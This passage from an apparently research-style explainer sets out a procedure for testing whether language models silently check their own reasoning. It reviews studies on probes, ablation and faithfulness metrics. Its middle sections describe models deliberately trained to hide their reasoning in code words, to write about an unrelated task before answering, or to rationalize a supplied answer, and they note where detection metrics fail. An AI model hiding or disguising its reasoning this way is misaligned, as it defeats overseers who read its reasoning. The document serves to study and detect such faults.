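Some of the wrong workings should also contain natural mistakes, meaning ones that a model made itself. After Wu and colleagues' training, a Qwen2.5 model recognized 94% of planted mistakes in small Sudoku puzzles, but only 8% of the natural mistakes made by its counterpart trained on correct solutions. In multiplication, it corrected 99% of planted mistakes and 40% of natural ones, even though the program that planted the mistakes could reproduce over 95% of the natural ones exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to learn to correct mistakes in the contexts where they naturally occur.

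The R1 models show a similar gap. When their thinking reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without planted errors, the reply gave the right answer only about 7% to 11% of the time. With planted errors, right answers followed uncorrected thinking in more than half of all cases. Part of the gap must come from difficulty, since natural mistakes tend to occur on problems the model finds hard, whereas planted ones occur on easy problems too.

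A model might also behave differently because it detects edits to its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models detect such edits only slightly better than chance, so this is probably a minor concern. Using the model's own wrong solutions as working A avoids the problem.

The model still writes out its working in this step. To test whether it checks its silent work, the experimenter has to patch the error into its hidden states, as in the earlier carry example.

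### The error signal

**Step 5.** The experimenter trains a probe on the hidden states just after working A to tell correct workings from incorrect ones, using the controls described earlier. A probe trained on planted errors should also work on natural ones, and it should improve on what can be predicted from the model's outputs alone. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the output-side information available when a model answers into one strong predictor of errors. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A probe that performs well by itself may mostly be detecting the model's general confidence.

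**Step 6 is to ablate the signal.** The experimenter uses half of the problems to find the attention heads or directions that carry the signal, then removes them on the other half by replacing their values with averages or values from other runs, rather than zeros. A second ablation removes the same number of randomly chosen parts from the same layers. In the running example, recovery falls from 0.55 to 0.08 after the targeted ablation but only to 0.47 after the random one, so 39 points of the drop depend on which parts were removed.

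As with any ablation, the experimenter should also confirm that the model can still do ordinary sums and hasn't just become more likely to accept A. If B's result is still more probable after a wrong A than after a correct one, the model can still distinguish the two.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* comes close to steps 4 to 6, using mistakes the model made on its own. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions without written reasoning, then saw its own answer and gave a one-letter verdict on it. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. A probe at the line break after the answer predicted the verdict, even though that position comes before the instruction to check. When the researchers corrupted the answer's hidden states, patching the line break restored some of the model's ability to detect errors. The last token of the answer also carried the signal, so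 ablating the line break alone could have made it look unimportant. This is good evidence of checking without written steps, but the researchers didn't vary the training, so we can't tell whether practice at written checks produced the ability.

### Reading the results

The next table gives the main patterns and the conclusion each one permits.

| Conclusion | Silent accuracy compared with controls | Errors in supplied working | Probe and ablation |
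|---|---|---|---|
| Real internal check | Usually higher, also on unfamiliar problems | Much more recovery than needless changes, on natural errors too | Signal present; targeted ablation removes recovery and random ablation doesn't |
| Better forward reasoning only | Higher, also on unfamiliar problems | No better than controls | No stronger signal than in controls |
| Shortcut | Higher on familiar problems only | Little recovery on unfamiliar problems or errors | Any signal fails on unfamiliar problems |
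| Unused signal | Higher or the same | Little or no recovery | Signal present; removing it changes nothing |
| Written reasoning displaced | Higher only when replies can be long | Corrections appear in the reply | Uninformative until the experimenter limits the reply |

The checks copy in the running example fits the first row if it also recovers from natural errors. Higher silent accuracy isn't required, because a model whose first answers are nearly always right gains little from checking them. If the controls recover just as often and lose the ability after the same ablation, the check is real but training on written checks didn't create it. Lee and colleagues found something like this when they disabled a similar check in Qwen2.5-3B before its reinforcement learning.

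A model's hidden states can carry a strong signal that its answers don't use. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether candidate conclusions were valid given some premises. It answered yes all 1,200 times, for 50% accuracy, while a probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers also trained probes with the premises removed or swapped, to find out how much of the signal came from the plausibility of the conclusion alone.

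Yuan and colleagues' error signal also seems to belong in that row. When they used their probe to choose among 12 attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. Subtracting the error direction from the hidden states left accuracy unchanged at 65%. Their patching experiment is less informative about whether the model uses the signal. Blending hidden states from correct and incorrect attempts in equal parts cut accuracy to zero, which suggests that the blend broke the model.

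### Models with known reasoning faults

These six steps could give a confident but wrong result, and nobody knows the true answer for an ordinary model. One remedy is to run the tests on models with known faults that researchers built in. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) did this for three tests of written reasoning.

In Binary Alternation, the model must find the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of zeros and ones alternate. In Calendar Arithmetic, it counts business days and works out dates. In Largest Island, it finds the biggest connected group of ones in a grid. These three tasks were chosen because written reasoning makes a large difference on them. Qwen3-4B scored 15% to 18% without it and 92.5% to 100% with it.

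They then trained versions of a different model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 examples per task. The healthy version learned from ordinary correct reasoning. The "encoded" version learned from the same reasoning written in a code where, for example, "minnow" stood for 1 and "salmon" for 2. The "internalized" version learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task and then give the right answer, so it might write about dates before answering a question about a string of bits. The "post-hoc" version had the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write plausible reasoning for it.

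Each of the three metrics changes the reasoning and measures the effect on the model's answer. Necessity removes the reasoning, Paraphrasability rewords it, and Substantivity replaces it with reasoning of the same length about another task. Write p for the probability of the model's original answer after its own reasoning, and p′ for the probability after the change. Necessity and Substantivity are both

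(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

and Paraphrasability is the same with the opposite sign. The next table gives the scores that Liu and colleagues expected.

| Version | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Post-hoc | About 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

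Each version's scores were tracked during training and compared with the healthy version's, with the difference measured in standard deviations. Necessity distinguished the post-hoc version from the healthy one, Paraphrasability distinguished the encoded version, and Substantivity distinguished the internalized version.

Some signals were more dependable than others. On Largest Island, the paraphrasing signal was clearest early in training and then faded. Across three ways of rewording the text, the encoded version's average score ranged from −0.020 to −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. Paraphrasability could therefore reveal a difference across many replies but couldn't reliably identify a single encoded reply. The encoded version's substantivity should have matched the healthy version's, but on Calendar Arithmetic it still differed at the last checkpoint. Liu and colleagues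 found it hard to train the encoded and internalized versions without losing accuracy, which may explain some of these deviations.

The formula can also be misleading when the model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.2, Necessity is 0.88. If it lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, Necessity is still 0.82, although the model would almost always give the same answer. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model needed its reasoning, and researchers should report both probabilities with the score.

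Two of the successes were also easier to achieve than they sound. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc version's reasoning, they left the correct answer in the prompt. Necessity was near zero because the model could copy that answer, so the result doesn't show that the metric would detect a model that had worked out its answer before writing. To measure Substantivity in the internalized version, they replaced irrelevant reasoning with other irrelevant reasoning, under the instruction the model had seen in training, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed.

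The internalized version is the most interesting for silent reasoning because its text can't supply the answer. The model might compute the answer while processing the irrelevant text, or as soon as it has read the question. Necessity should distinguish these cases, since the model needs the text only in the first. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has always written something before answering may also do worse without any text because the format is unfamiliar. A fairer test would give the model a little practice at the format, then require it to answer silently.

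### Whether built-in faults resemble natural ones

A test that detects a fault researchers have induced may miss the same fault when it arises naturally. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared the two cases using about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They first told models to justify a given answer, much as Liu and colleagues did with their post-hoc version, and probes could detect this reasoning in all seven models tested. But when they applied such probes to the human-labelled cases from the two models they could probe, they found no reliable transfer.

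They also collected cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer after a hint without mentioning the hint. Probes trained on these cases from mathematics problems did transfer to labelled reasoning with wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B, with an average AUROC of 0.616 across layers, but not in Qwen2.5 7B. So the fault that was easiest to build and detect was the least like natural faults. Wu and colleagues' planted and natural mistakes differed in the same way.

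Tests that remove reasoning steps can even produce reversed rankings. One such metric had an AUROC of 0.349 on the human labels, so it tended to score unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that when a model has really solved a problem, it can often recover from a missing step, which makes its reasoning look unnecessary. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise found that one of its measures of necessity ranked two models in the wrong order.

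Another approach uses tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, labelled 3,066 pieces of reasoning from ten models this way. Most existing faithfulness metrics did little better than chance. The best AUROC was 0.70 for whole pieces of reasoning and 0.59 for single steps. Researchers can also edit a fact inside a model so that they know which of two explanations is faithful, as in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), but this depends on the edit working. A check based on the probability the model assigned to each explanation supported the edits almost every time for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies.

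The ablation in step 6 needs testing too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits, which are sets of connected parts that might explain a behaviour, including some from models with known mechanisms. The usual method replaces everything outside a circuit and scores how well the circuit reproduces the model's outputs. When the paper compared circuits of equal size that four search methods had found in language models, the better-scoring circuit reproduced the model's answers less well in 13% to 24% of pairs.

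The choice of replacement values made a large difference. On a task about comparing years, using hand-edited circuits, the score chose wrongly in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. This comparison somewhat favours values from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used them to decide which circuit was better. Even so, a result from step 6 is much more convincing if it holds with more than one kind of replacement.

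None of these studies built a model with a known internal check. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a training method that could supply one. It randomly corrupts values in the model's latent state, so the model has to detect and correct them to do well. The six steps should find a check in a model trained this way, no check in a model trained to write "checked, correct" after every answer, and an unused signal in a model trained to label workings as right or wrong but always give A's result. If the procedure sorted these models correctly, its results for ordinary models would be more credible.

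### Closed models

Outside researchers can't carry out most of this procedure on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. They can't do steps 5 and 6 because probing and ablation require access to hidden states. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but a model that has already practised written checks can't serve as a clean control for step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are possible only if users can switch off the model's reasoning, which Greenblatt couldn't do with Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues' metrics can be used only if the service lets researchers supply the reasoning and see the probability of a chosen answer after it.

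Outsiders can put the two workings from step 4 in an ordinary prompt and measure how often a closed model rejects a wrong working, provided the model answers with a single number and no hidden reasoning. A high recovery rate with few needless changes would show that the model can silently tell right working from wrong. To find out whether training on written checks gave it that ability, the developer would have to train the matched copies.
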